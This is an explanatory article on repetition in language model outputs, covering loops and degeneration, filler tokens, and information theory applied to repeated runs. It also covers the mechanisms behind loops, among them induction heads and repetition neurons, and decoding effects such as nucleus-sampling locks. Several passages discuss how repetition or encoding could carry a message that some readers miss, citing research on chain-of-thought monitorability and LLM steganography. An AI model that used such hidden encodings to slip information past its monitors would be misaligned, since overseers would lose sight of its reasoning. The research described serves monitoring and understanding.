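# Repetition in Language Model Outputs: When It Carries Information and When It Is Degeneration

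## What kinds of repetition do language models produce?

Repetition in language model outputs is the recurrence of the same word, phrase, sentence or line of reasoning within a generated text. Much of it is ordinary, since tables, songs and proofs all repeat. The best-known faulty kind is the loop, in which the same text keeps recurring, verbatim or with trivial changes, without progress. Loops are one form of what researchers call degeneration, the breakdown of generated text into repetitive, generic or incoherent output. Experiments have also found useful repetition. Pairs of software agents have learned to communicate in strings of repeated symbols, and some models answer questions more accurately when a row of dots separates the question from the answer.

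### How a model produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program then picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text, so the model reads its own earlier output at every step. The cycle stops when the program picks a special end-of-sequence token or the text reaches the operator's length limit.

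The rule for picking each token strongly affects repetition. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. The usual alternative is to draw a token at random according to the probabilities, with a setting called temperature that makes the draw more or less random. In effect, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If two candidates start at 0.6 and 0.4, a temperature of 0.5 moves them to about 0.69 and 0.31, while a temperature of 2 moves them to about 0.55 and 0.45. As T approaches zero, the probability of the top candidate approaches one, so a temperature of zero is greedy decoding. There is then no random choice that could break a repetition once it has started.

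Reasoning models write a chain of thought, which can run to thousands of tokens, before they give an answer. Developers train many of these models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and training makes the text of rewarded attempts more likely. The reward usually depends on the final answer, so it puts little direct pressure on the chain of thought to stay tidy or even readable.

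Long chains of thought give reasoning models more opportunity to loop. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) ran nine open reasoning models on problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, and all nine looped at low temperature. Under greedy decoding, the share of responses that looped ranged from 4% for QwQ-32B, which has 32 billion parameters, to 76% for a model with 1.5 billion. To avoid such loops, most providers of reasoning models recommend a fairly high temperature.

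### The kinds of repetition

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Verbatim loop | "We'll produce answer in plain text. We'll produce answer in plain text. We'll …" |
| Loop with a changing counter | "14. Tomato 15. Tomato 16. Tomato" |
| Semantic loop | "Maybe I misread this. Let me go back. Perhaps I have the question wrong." |
| Filler tokens | a question, then ". . . . . . . . . .", then the answer |
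| Repeated symbols in agents' messages | 3, 4, 4, 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Ordinary useful repetition | the word "Paid" in every row of a list of invoices |

The sentence about plain text comes from Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models. Pipis and colleagues noticed that these models often solved a problem, gave the answer and then repeated sentences like this one indefinitely. *DharmaOCR* (Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026), a paper on models that transcribe scanned pages, explains why verbatim loops tend to continue. A looping model does not emit its end-of-sequence token, so it keeps generating text until it reaches the length limit. In some cases, one such request can nearly double the computing time a server spends on a whole set of requests. Models can also loop without a hard problem or a long chain of thought. In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), researchers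 asked several models to tell the story of Cinderella and had to penalise repeated tokens because the base models otherwise looped under greedy decoding, even without interference.

Repetition can count as verbatim despite small variations. Under the definition in *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026), a loop can include small substitutions as long as the same pattern keeps recurring. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) distinguishes a "tight loop", which repeats the same short phrase, from a collapsed list, in which the model keeps numbering the entries but gives the same answer for several of them. Those entries differ only in their numbers.

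In a semantic loop, a model repeats the same idea or step in different words. Pipis and colleagues give a long example from OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small reasoning model, under greedy decoding. In the problem, twelve letters are randomly split into six pairs, and each pair forms a two-letter word with its letters in alphabetical order. The model had to find the probability that the alphabetically last word contains G. It counted the possible pairings correctly. It then restated the rule for forming a word several times in different phrasing, restated the goal of the problem several times, and returned to the rule. By the end, it was repeating "so the word is the two letters in order" verbatim.

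In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) found the same order in other models. They grouped sentences by the model's internal activity and saw that differently worded sentences were cycling through the same groups before any text repeated exactly. However, a semantic loop need not end in a verbatim one. In another trace from Pipis and colleagues, OpenThinker3-1.5B made the same mistake, reached the same contradiction and started again several times, until a new mistake sent its reasoning in a different direction.

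Filler tokens have no content about the problem. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, put rows of dots, counting sequences or the alphabet between a question and its answer, and allowed no written reasoning. On systems of equations, the accuracy of DeepSeek V3, a large open model, rose from 31% to 61%. Dots, numbers and letters gave similar gains, so the gain cannot depend on what any particular filler means. The experimenters supplied most of the filler, but when they gave a later model, Kimi K2.5, examples and told it not to reason in words, it wrote its own filler in 71% of attempts and also became more accurate.

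Repetition also appears in emergent protocols, which are codes that agents develop by themselves while researchers train them to solve a task together. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019) trained two small networks on a guessing game. The speaker received one of 1,000 inputs and sent a string of symbols, from which the listener had to name the input. The strings were long and full of repeats, such as 3, 4, 4, 4 followed by a run of 1s and a run of 4s. In the training runs that the team counted as successful, the listener named more than 99% of the inputs correctly. That figure measures accuracy on whole messages, so it doesn't show what the length of any one run of repeated symbols contributes.

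Ordinary text often repeats itself. Songs have refrains, and writers restate their conclusions at the end of an argument. Many human languages double words as part of their grammar. In Indonesian, for example, *orang* means "person" and *orang-orang* means "people". Mathematical working also reuses expressions. When Pipis and colleagues tried a looser rule for detecting loops, nearly all the extra responses it caught were false alarms, including a solution that repeated an awkward fraction because the calculation required it.

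Suppressing such repetition shows how much a text depends on it. Operators can set a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) reports that penalties strong enough to suppress loops also damage formatting and fluency. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, a high penalty turned the stock refusal "I cannot help with that" into "I cannot help with thus", because the model had already used the normal wording. At the same setting, 22 of 30 attempts at one programming task ran to the maximum length while their syntax broke down.

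Useful repetition and a loop can look almost alike. Duan and colleagues asked models for the first 250 decimal places of 1/193. The digits repeat every 192 places, so a correct answer includes some repetition. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B worked out the 192-digit cycle correctly, but when it wrote out the answer, it repeated a block of 25 digits instead. Only the arithmetic shows that the longer cycle is right and the shorter one is a fault. Larger commercial models looped less often. On the team's 700 problems designed to provoke loops, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 each looped about 5% of the time with reasoning switched on, nearly always on digits.

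### The same string as a fault and as a message

In 2017 researchers at Facebook trained pairs of bots to bargain. Facebook's *Deal or no deal* describes the game, in which both bots see the same items, such as two books, one hat and three balls, and must agree on how to split them. Each bot values the items differently. The bots were not rewarded for keeping to English, and they drifted away from it. One produced the line "i i can i i i everything else", which Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, translates as "I'll have three, and you have everything else". On Kahn's reading, the repeated i's express a bid, whereas a row of i's in the middle of a transcription model's copy of a scanned page would clearly be degeneration, with one token repeated in place of the text.

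Kahn gives no test of that translation, and the rest of the conversation gives reason for caution. Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me to* (2017), a post on a linguistics blog, reprints it. The number of i's changes from turn to turn, as a count would, but the other bot's line, "balls have zero to me to me to me" and so on, hardly changes. The post likens the exchange to Google Translate's output on nonsensical input. A spokesperson for the Facebook lab told a journalist that such conversations sometimes still led to a deal. That is weak evidence for a code, since two bots can reach a deal without the repeated words having helped.

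In a similar bargaining game, *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) gave two agents a shared reward and a channel for arbitrary symbols. In one game, agent A sent 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 and agent B sent 6, 6, 6, 4, 7, 4. A classifier trained to guess the agents' private values for the items from their messages was right 81% of the time for B and 26% for A, compared with 20% for a baseline without the messages. Both agents repeated symbols, but B's messages depended on what B valued, while A's carried almost no information about A's values.

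### Three ways repetition can matter

Repetition can give a reader information, as B's sixes and fours did and as a refrain or a doubled Indonesian noun does. The reader may be a person, another model or a small classifier. The test is whether the text improves that reader's decisions, which researchers can measure.

Repetition can also help the model compute. Each dot in a row of filler gives the model another position at which to work on the problem before it answers, even though the repeated dots add no information for a human reader.

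A loop can also be evidence of the model's state without describing that state. Duan and colleagues found that loops generally begin when the reasoning reaches an impasse. Consistent with this, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its responses to hard contest problems and 13% of those to easy ones. The Phi-4 reasoning models, however, looped more on the easy problems. Pipis and colleagues tentatively suggest that these models tend to loop after they have found the answer. A loop may therefore mean that the model is stuck or that it has finished, and telling which requires some knowledge of the model.

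The three can overlap. Brauer and colleagues could read intermediate results from the model's internal states at the filler positions with 82% to 94% accuracy, so the dots that helped the model compute were also evidence for anyone who could inspect those states. A loop may also do none of the three. By the two-hundredth copy of "We'll produce answer in plain text", the model has already solved the problem and written the answer, and the latest copy shows nothing about the model that the first few didn't.

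## What does it mean for repetition to carry information?

Repeating a sentence can inform a reader only if the text could have continued differently. In a list of invoices, the word "Paid" is informative if each row could have read "Unpaid", but not if the accounting software prints "Paid" in every row whether or not the invoice was paid. Information theory, the mathematical study of communication, makes this idea exact. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) sets meaning aside and treats a message as one selection from a set of possible messages. The larger the set, the more a reader can learn from each selection. If a teletype machine can send any of 32 symbols, each symbol carries up to five bits of information, because 2⁵ = 32.

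### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a variable X measures how uncertain its value is before anyone sees it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of the value x, and the sum runs over all possible values. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has 0 bits.

Mutual information measures how much one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

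I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after the reader has seen X. Mutual information is zero when X and Y are independent and equals H(Y) when X completely determines Y.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), a paper on making models' reasoning easier to monitor, gives a minimal example with two kinds of reasoning and two kinds of output. If both outputs follow each kind of reasoning equally often, the mutual information between reasoning and output is zero. If the two kinds of reasoning are equally common and each always leads to a different output, the mutual information is one bit. This is true even if each kind of reasoning always leads to the output that contradicts it, because a reader who knows the pattern can predict the output perfectly by expecting the opposite of what the reasoning suggests. If the model always produces the same reasoning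 and the same output, the mutual information is zero because there is nothing left to predict.

### The same run with and without a message

Suppose a program receives a number from 1 to 16, each equally likely, and prints the word "red" that many times. A reader who hasn't seen the output has log₂ 16 = 4 bits of uncertainty about the number. Counting the words removes all of it, so the run carries 4 bits about the number. Now suppose a looping model prints "red" until it reaches a token limit that leaves room for 11 copies. Its run length is always 11, so the length has zero entropy and carries no information about anything. When the program receives the number 11, its output is identical to the model's.

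Inspecting that string cannot show which process produced it. An investigator needs to know what the same source prints in other circumstances, whether the repetition changes along with something else, and what that something is. If operators set different limits, the looping model's run length varies with the limit and so carries information about it, but still none about the number.

Each further "red" in the reporting program's run carries information because it rules out one more number. A run reaches 11 copies with probability 6/16, so seeing 11 copies gives the reader log₂(16/6), or about 1.4 bits. The program then stops with probability 1/6, and seeing it stop gives the other 2.6 bits. The reader therefore needs to see where the run ends to get all 4 bits. If a token limit cut every run off at 10 copies, the reader could not tell 10 from any higher number, and the average information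 would fall from 4 bits to about 2.8.

A sender can vary which item repeats and where the run appears in the text, as well as the number of repeats. If the program could choose among eight words, that choice would add at most 3 bits, and if it could put the run in any of four paragraphs, the position would add at most 2 more. If all the choices were equally likely and independent, one run could carry 9 bits, but a reader who only counted the repeats would recover 4. Software that collapses every run into a single copy would destroy the count but keep the word and the position.

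An experiment therefore has to alter each of these features separately to show which ones matter. Cao and colleagues trained a classifier on their bargaining agents' unaltered messages, so its success with agent B's messages does not show whether the information was in the choice of symbols, the number of repeats or their order.

### How long a loop runs without a message

To judge whether run lengths carry a message, an investigator first needs to know what lengths a loop produces when there is none. In the simplest model, each cycle leads to another with the same probability r, whatever the prompt and however long the loop has already run. The run length N then follows a geometric distribution:

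P(N = n) = (1 − r) rⁿ⁻¹, with mean 1/(1 − r)

At r = 0.99 the mean is 100 cycles, but individual runs vary widely. Half end within 69 cycles, and about 5% go past 300.

*When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) derives r, the probability of another cycle, from the probabilities of single tokens. A model completes one more copy only if it picks the expected token at every position, so r is the product of those probabilities. In a ten-token sentence where each token has a 99.9% chance, r is about 0.99. If r never rises above that value, the paper's formula gives an average of at most 99 further copies, or 100 including the existing one.

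Small changes in r, the probability that a loop continues for another cycle, have large effects because the probability compounds. Under the geometric model, lowering r from 0.99 to 0.95 cuts the share of loops that run past 100 cycles from 37% to 0.6%. For this reason, *FOCUS & RePAIR* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) treats the start of a loop separately from its persistence. Whether a loop starts may also carry information about the prompt, even if the loop's length does not.

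Run lengths from this model are hard to predict. At r = 0.99 their entropy is about 8 bits, twice that of the number in the "red" example, but none of those bits is about the prompt, the problem or the answer. Variation is therefore necessary for a message but not sufficient.

Real loops depart from the geometric model, and most of the known reasons don't involve a message either. One is that r rises as a loop goes on. Pipis and colleagues showed this in a model trained on artificial traces. When one in a thousand of those traces looped endlessly, the model's probability of repeating rose towards 1 as a loop persisted. Without the looping traces, it stayed roughly constant, as the geometric model assumes. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) measured real loops in GPT-2 and Pythia, two older families of open models. The gap between the model's scores for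 the repeated token and for its closest rival grew over the first cycles and then levelled off.

Run lengths follow a very different pattern when r rises than when it is constant. Suppose a model continues with probability 0.5 after the first copy, 0.9 after the second and 0.99 from then on. Half the runs stop after one copy, while the 45% that reach a third average 102 copies in total. With a constant r and the same overall mean, only about 2% of runs would stop after one copy. An investigator who expected a geometric pattern would therefore find far too many very short runs and might suspect a code.

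Token limits also distort the lengths. If the limit leaves room for 50 cycles and r is 0.99, 61% of runs reach the fiftieth cycle and are cut off there. Chen and Wang saw many loops end this way when they asked models for structured output such as tables and lists. At a temperature of 0.6, with no other restriction on the choice of tokens, 53 of 360 outputs from Qwen3-4B and 40 of 360 from Llama-3.1-8B looped until the 3,000-token limit, although the models had some chance of leaving the loop at every step.

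Other patterns would be harder to explain as a loop. If all run lengths from 1 to 16 were equally common and no run was longer, neither a constant r nor a rising one could account for it, though a template with sixteen slots might. A good fit to the geometric model also doesn't rule out a message. A sender could print one copy for a value that occurs half the time, two for a value that occurs a quarter of the time, three for an eighth, and so on. The run lengths would match the geometric model with r = 0.5 exactly, and a reader could still recover every value.

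The decisive test is therefore to compare the run lengths with whatever they might carry information about, but this comparison can also mislead when there are few transcripts. Suppose an analyst collects one looping transcript for each of 16 prompts. At r = 0.99, there is about an even chance that all 16 lengths differ. If they do, each length matches exactly one prompt, and applying the mutual information formula directly to these 16 cases gives 4 bits, even though the lengths are due to chance alone. The analyst can avoid this error by working out a decoding rule on some transcripts and testing it on others from the same prompts.

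### Repeats that add no new message

A sender with nothing new to say may still have a good reason to repeat. MacKay, in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, a standard textbook, imagines a faulty disk drive that flips each stored bit with a probability of 10%. A three-fold repetition code stores 0 as 000 and 1 as 111, and the reader takes a majority vote on each group of three. The vote fails only if at least two of the three copies flip:

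3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

Storing each bit three times and taking the majority value lowers the error rate from 10% to 2.8%, but the drive then holds only a third as much data. The second and third copies add no new message, since the sender still chooses only between 0 and 1, but they help the reader recover the original. One noisy copy gives the reader an average of 0.53 bits of information about the original, and three give 0.86. Without noise, the first copy gives the full bit, so the others add nothing.

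In information theory, this kind of surplus is called redundancy. Tokens in a transcript normally reach the reader unchanged, so repetition could only protect against other errors, such as those from random token choices at a high temperature or from a reader missing part of the text. Error correction is also a poor explanation for very long loops. MacKay calculates that about 60 copies are enough to cut the faulty drive's error rate to one in 10¹⁵, so the next few hundred would correct almost nothing.

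### Low entropy does not mean empty

Repetitive text has low entropy per token and compresses well. Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) links these properties by defining the entropy of a language as the average number of binary digits per letter in the most efficient translation of its text into binary. Text that is easier to predict needs fewer digits.

Text can carry a message even when it averages very little information per word. Runs in the "red" example average 8.5 words, so their 4 bits come to 0.47 bits per word. If the program printed a thousand copies for each unit, the same 4 bits would be spread over an average of 8,500 words, or about 0.0005 bits per word. A good compression program would reduce a run of 11,000 copies to little more than the word "red" and the count, which is the whole message. A filter that flags highly compressible text will flag both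 this run and a loop that ran into its token limit, without distinguishing between them.

In the successful runs of Chaabouni and colleagues, agents that invented their own codes used symbols more unevenly, and so with lower entropy, than any reference code in the comparison. *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages* (2019) found that successful agents tend towards the lowest message entropy that their task allows.

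High entropy doesn't prove that a string carries a message either. Shannon printed a string whose letters were chosen from a five-letter alphabet using a table of random numbers. Each letter had the maximum possible entropy for that alphabet, about 2.3 bits, but the string carried no message.

### Information that a particular reader can use

Mutual information measures what a reader with unlimited computing power could learn from a text, so it gives odd results for encrypted text. Under RSA, a widely used encryption scheme, that reader could work out the original message from the encrypted version and the public key. The encrypted text therefore has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the original does, although it is useless to an ordinary reader without the secret key.

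Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced the ideal reader with a chosen family of readers, V. Each reader assigns probabilities to the possible values of Y, and the score is the average of −log₂ of the probability given to the true value, so lower is better. H_V(Y|X) is the best score that any reader in the family can reach after seeing X, and H_V(Y) is the best score without it. The usable information is the improvement:

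I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If the family of readers V contains every possible reader, usable information equals mutual information. Encrypted text has close to zero usable information for readers without the key. Decrypting the text raises its usable information, whereas no amount of processing can raise the mutual information between a text and something else. Estimates of mutual information for complex data are notoriously poor, but Xu and colleagues proved that analysts can reliably estimate usable information from samples when V is simple enough.

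In the "red" example, how much information the text carries depends on the reader. A reader who can count gets all 4 bits, while one who can only tell runs of up to 8 from longer ones gets 1 bit. Now suppose the program first scrambles the numbers with a fixed secret table, so that 1 becomes 11, 2 becomes 4, and so on. Each length still corresponds to exactly one number, so the mutual information is still 4 bits. But readers who can only take the length at face value or ignore it do best to ignore it, so the usable information for them is zero. On a single text, a reader who trusts the wrong interpretation can do worse than one who never saw the text, so the version of the measure for single cases can be negative, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes.

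*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) extends usable information from predictions to other results, such as how many tasks a reader gets right. It uses this extension to define the steganographic gap, which compares a reader suspected of knowing a code with a similar reader who does not know it.

Language models can fail to extract the information that repetition carries. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) gave five small models a list with the word "apple" ten times and asked for the count. Llama-3.2-1B always answered 8, and Llama-3.2-3B always answered 14. Two of the Qwen models counted correctly, but when "banana" replaced one "apple", they detected it only at the end positions of the list. The two Llama models would miss a message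 that depended on the exact count, and the Qwen models would often miss one that depended on the position of an odd word.

The Llama models did register the count. Venkatesh fitted a simple linear formula to the internal activity of Llama-3.2-1B and recovered the true number of repeats almost perfectly at every layer after the first step of processing, though the test used only 13 lists, with 3 to 15 repeats each. Near the end of the network, one block replaced the correct count with a fixed wrong answer, and switching that block off changed the answer. The model's answer did not depend on the count, even though the linear formula could recover it.

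### Information, use and evidence

By contrast, the filler dots that Brauer and colleagues inserted helped DeepSeek V3 solve the equations, even though the dots carried no information about them.

Mutual information cannot show whether a model uses its own repetition, because it is symmetric (I(X; Y) = I(Y; X)). Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* that a chain of thought can share information with the final output even when it only explains that output after the fact. They also prove that some shared information is necessary but not sufficient for a chain of thought to help a monitor. The information may concern parts of the output that don't matter to the monitor, or the monitor may misread how the reasoning leads to the output. To test whether the model uses a repetition, experimenters have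 to intervene by removing, shortening or replacing the repeats, then check whether the answer changes.

Repetition can also be evidence for an observer without being a message or helping the model. If loops tend to start on hard problems, a loop carries information about difficulty, as a cough does about illness. Suppose that half of the problems are hard, and that a model loops in 50% of its responses to hard problems and 10% of its responses to easy ones. Learning whether a response looped then gives an observer about 0.15 bits of information, on average, about whether the problem is hard. An observer who sees a loop should raise the probability that the problem is hard from 50% to about 83%. If the model looped more often on easy problems, seeing a loop should lower that probability.

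## Why does a model keep repeating once it has started?

Most research on loops builds on *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019). The team had GPT-2 Large, which has 762 million parameters, continue the openings of 5,000 web pages for up to 200 tokens each. Under greedy decoding, 74% of the continuations ended in a phrase repeated at least three times, compared with 0.28% of human text.

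The model assigned a far higher probability to the repetitive text than to the human text. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step, was 12.4 for human writing and 1.5 for greedy output. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that people avoid stating the obvious, so their writing keeps departing from the most predictable wording, whereas greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token. The researchers also noticed that each repetition of a phrase raised the probability of the next one, even when the phrase was a random string of words.

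### How each copy makes the next more likely

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this feedback, called self-reinforcement, in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love", where "oranges" has already followed the same words once. They then repeated whole sentences up to 100 times and recorded the probability of every token in every copy.

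One earlier copy of a sentence raised the probability of more than 90% of its tokens, and further copies raised the probabilities more until they levelled off. This happened even with sentences made of random words, but the probabilities rose faster in ordinary sentences because their tokens started out more probable. Greedy decoding also produces sentences with high-probability tokens. Once it returns to the start of an earlier sentence, the matching words make a second copy more likely, and two copies make a third even more likely.

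Xu and colleagues suggest that their model keeps repeating because it learned to look for the same context earlier in the text and copy whatever came next. It can't have learned to repeat by imitating loops, since only about 0.02% of the sentences in its training text directly repeated the one before. Further training can weaken this tendency. The team trained the model on sentences repeated many times, teaching it to give each copy only a fixed fraction of the previous copy's probability. Loops became rarer, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before.

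Repetition also reinforces itself in newer models. Chen and Wang repeated passages up to 200 times in eleven models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. After 200 copies, the odds in favour of a typical token in the loop ranged from about 400 to 1 in Llama-3.2-3B to about 65 million to 1 in Gemma-2-9B. However, a model is most likely to leave a loop at the token it is least certain about. With unrestricted sampling, the typical chance of leaving at some point during a copy was still about 10% in Llama-3.2-3B, but only 0.016% in Qwen3-8B.

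### Which parts of the network do the copying?

Most language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and neurons, which process the result at the current position.

Some attention heads, called induction heads, specialise in copying. When the current token has appeared before, an induction head attends to the token that followed it last time and makes that token more probable. If a text contains "The cat sat on the mat" and later returns to "The cat", the head promotes "sat". Copying "sat" creates another match, so the head then promotes "on". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) notes that these heads tend to be good at repeating whole sequences. The same operation also lets a model reuse an unfamiliar name or follow a pattern in its prompt.

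Models need these heads to copy patterns. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this by setting the output of every induction head to zero while models predicted artificial token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and a model with 3 billion did much worse. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. The experiment did not involve loops in ordinary text, so it does not show how many of those loops induction heads cause.

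Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked for neurons that become more active when a loop begins. They collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four models and compared every neuron's average activity in the 30 tokens before the repetition started with its average in the 30 tokens after. A small number of neurons stood out, mostly in the middle layers and the last layer. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that those in the middle layers detect the repetition and those in the last layer drive the copying.

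The team then tested the neurons on new texts. Switching them off at the start of a loop removed up to 25% of the loops, or 35% with the best settings, and left the text grammatical. Adding activity to the neurons produced loops in texts that had none. In one case, the model finished its current sentence and then went back to copying sentences from before the intervention. Adding activity to randomly chosen neurons also caused many loops, though fewer, so general disruption can start a loop too. The team estimates that repetition neurons account for roughly 30% of the problem, and the cause of the rest is unknown.

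The way a program stores earlier text can make repetition worse. Programs cache each token's intermediate results to save time, and some save memory by discarding the tokens that receive little attention. *LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that during a loop, some attention heads fix on the latest copies of the repeated text. A cache that ranks tokens by attention then keeps those copies and discards the more varied text that might have led the model out of the loop. Deleting the repeated stretch from the cache cut the share of looping outputs by more than 90 percentage points on prompts designed to cause loops.

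### The same loop from different causes

Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, asked whether identical loops can arise in different ways. They gave Pythia-1.4B the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 human-written sentences and had it continue them for up to 300 tokens under greedy decoding. The model fell into a repeating cycle in 82% of cases. On a set of 1,000 sentences, the rate was 99% for a Pythia model with 70 million parameters and 83% for one with 6.9 billion.

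For each loop, the researchers then made a second prompt containing only the repeated text, written twice. The model continued it with the same cycle. This gave them pairs of identical loops, one that arose from ordinary text and one that they had induced with copies.

Within these pairs, the repeated tokens in the natural loops had high probabilities from the first cycle, while those in the induced loops started much lower and rose sharply around the second. In later cycles, the probabilities were high in both. Part of the early gap comes from the design, because a natural loop consists of tokens that the model had already ranked first, whereas the first copy in an induced loop appears without its original context.

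The attention heads differed too. Two heads promoted the loop in both conditions, but in natural loops they peaked only after about two cycles. One other head was active mainly in natural loops and another mainly in induced ones. In natural loops, most heads promoted the repetition at least slightly, while in induced loops a few heads contributed most of the effect and some promoted other tokens. This suggests that a natural loop can start through one mechanism, with the copying heads becoming active once the text contains enough copies. This account is tentative because Mahaut and Franzon inferred each head's contribution from its output and did not switch any heads off. In the smallest model, the same two heads dominated both kinds of loop.

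Random sampling also affected natural and induced loops differently. Under greedy decoding, both prompts in one pair led to endless copies of "Mortal Kombat: Legacy 720p HD Free Download". With a little randomness, the natural prompt led to a loop about a different film, and with more randomness the loop disappeared. The induced loop kept the same text even when the program sampled from all tokens.

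An observer therefore cannot tell from the repeated text alone what is sustaining it. Distinguishing the possible causes requires examining the token probabilities or the model's internal activity, or rerunning the model with different settings. Because the causes can differ, a remedy that ends one loop may fail on another that looks the same.

### Does the cause lie in the training data or the network?

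Researchers also disagree about why models acquire this tendency. In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) trace it to the training data. They sorted the texts in each of five collections by how repetitive they were, split each collection into six parts and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output, and they amplified the repetition more than tenfold.

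Text that repeats more may also differ in subject or style, so the team ran a more direct test. During training, they randomly hid repeated phrases from the model's attention, which stopped it from relying on earlier copies to predict later ones. They measured the share of two-word sequences in the output that were repeats:

| Training on Wikipedia text | Repeated two-word sequences |
|---|---|
| Normal | 47% |
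| Hiding random tokens | 38% |
| Hiding repeated phrases | 10% |
| Human text, for comparison | 4% |

In the middle rows, the team hid the same number of tokens, so the difference between those rows comes from which tokens it hid. The change that brought the improvement also raised the model's perplexity on real text from 22 to 28, which suggests that copying helps the model predict ordinary writing and that loops are a side effect of copying.

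Li and colleagues also argue that rival explanations reduce to this one, but their evidence for that is weaker. One rival explanation blames the training objective. ScaleGrad, a method based on that explanation, discourages any word that has already appeared, and it cut repetition from 47% to 12%. Applying ScaleGrad only to repeated words, which made up 19% of the text, cut repetition to 18%. Applying it to a random 19% of the text still cut repetition to 23%, so most of the benefit did not depend on singling out repeats.

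In *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) compared 17 existing models instead of training new ones. Each test starts from two random tokens. A program adds the model's most probable next token, drops the oldest token and repeats the process, so the model always sees only two tokens. The census counts how many of 96 starts end with a single token repeating forever, such as a line break.

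Several of the models were trained on the same text collection, the Pile, and were similar in size, but their results differed widely. At around 150 million parameters, 43% of starts ended this way in Pythia, 5% in GPT-Neo and none in RWKV and Mamba, two models with other designs. Pythia and GPT-Neo also differed across a wide range of sizes. Most of these Pythia and GPT-Neo models ended up at the line break most often, but only the Pythia models stayed there. Training data and size alone therefore do not determine the outcome of this test.

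The census cannot refute the experiment, as Vera Zúñiga acknowledges. Li and colleagues changed how models learned from repetition and saw loops become rarer. The census was observational, and the models it compares also differ in their tokenizers, training schedules and other choices. Its results suggest that something besides the data matters, but the data could still matter a great deal.

The census also limits each model to a two-token window, so the model's output cannot depend on whether a sentence has already appeared once or fifty times, and the census does not measure self-reinforcement. When Vera Zúñiga widened the window to 16 tokens in separate work, the measure fell to zero in four of six models, and adding nine tokens of prompt could change how a model was classified. Nobody has established how the measure relates to loops in ordinary output.

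The two accounts may also describe stages of one process. Vera Zúñiga cites a 2026 finding by Aoyama and Wilcox that the amount of repetition in training text determines whether induction heads form. On that view, the data pushes the model towards copying, and the network's design and training determine how it copies.

### Why random sampling may not end a loop

Randomness helps most at the start of a loop, when other tokens still have a reasonable probability that self-reinforcement will soon reduce. Lee and colleagues found the start of each loop, replaced its first two tokens with other likely candidates and let the model continue. The share of repetitive outputs fell from 26.6% to 10.8% under greedy decoding and from 5.9% to 0.7% under random sampling.

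Sampling from every possible token instead makes the text incoherent, because there is a substantial chance of drawing one of the tens of thousands of unlikely tokens. In one example from Holtzman and colleagues, GPT-2 invented an animal called the "umidauda". To fix this, they proposed nucleus sampling, or top-p sampling, which ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold p, and draws from that group. With p at 0.95, 0.36% of continuations ended in a loop, close to the rate in human-written text.

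Once a loop has started, however, the same rule can make it permanent. Suppose the looping token has a probability of 0.97 and the threshold p is 0.95. That token reaches the threshold alone, so the program discards all the others and always picks that one. If every token in a ten-token sentence has this probability and keeps it, the loop cannot end. Without the threshold, the model would complete another copy with a probability of 0.97¹⁰, or about 0.74, and would write about three more copies on average.

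Chen and Wang call such a position locked. They proved that for any threshold above 0.5, a position locks exactly when the looping token's probability reaches the threshold. A loop is inescapable only if every position is locked and stays locked in later copies. If one token in the sentence had a probability of 0.90 and the next most likely token had 0.06, the program would keep both, and the model would have about a 6% chance of leaving the loop at that position in each copy.

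In their tests, repeated sentences often reached this state. With p at 0.9, half were locked at every position after 5 to 71 copies, depending on the model.

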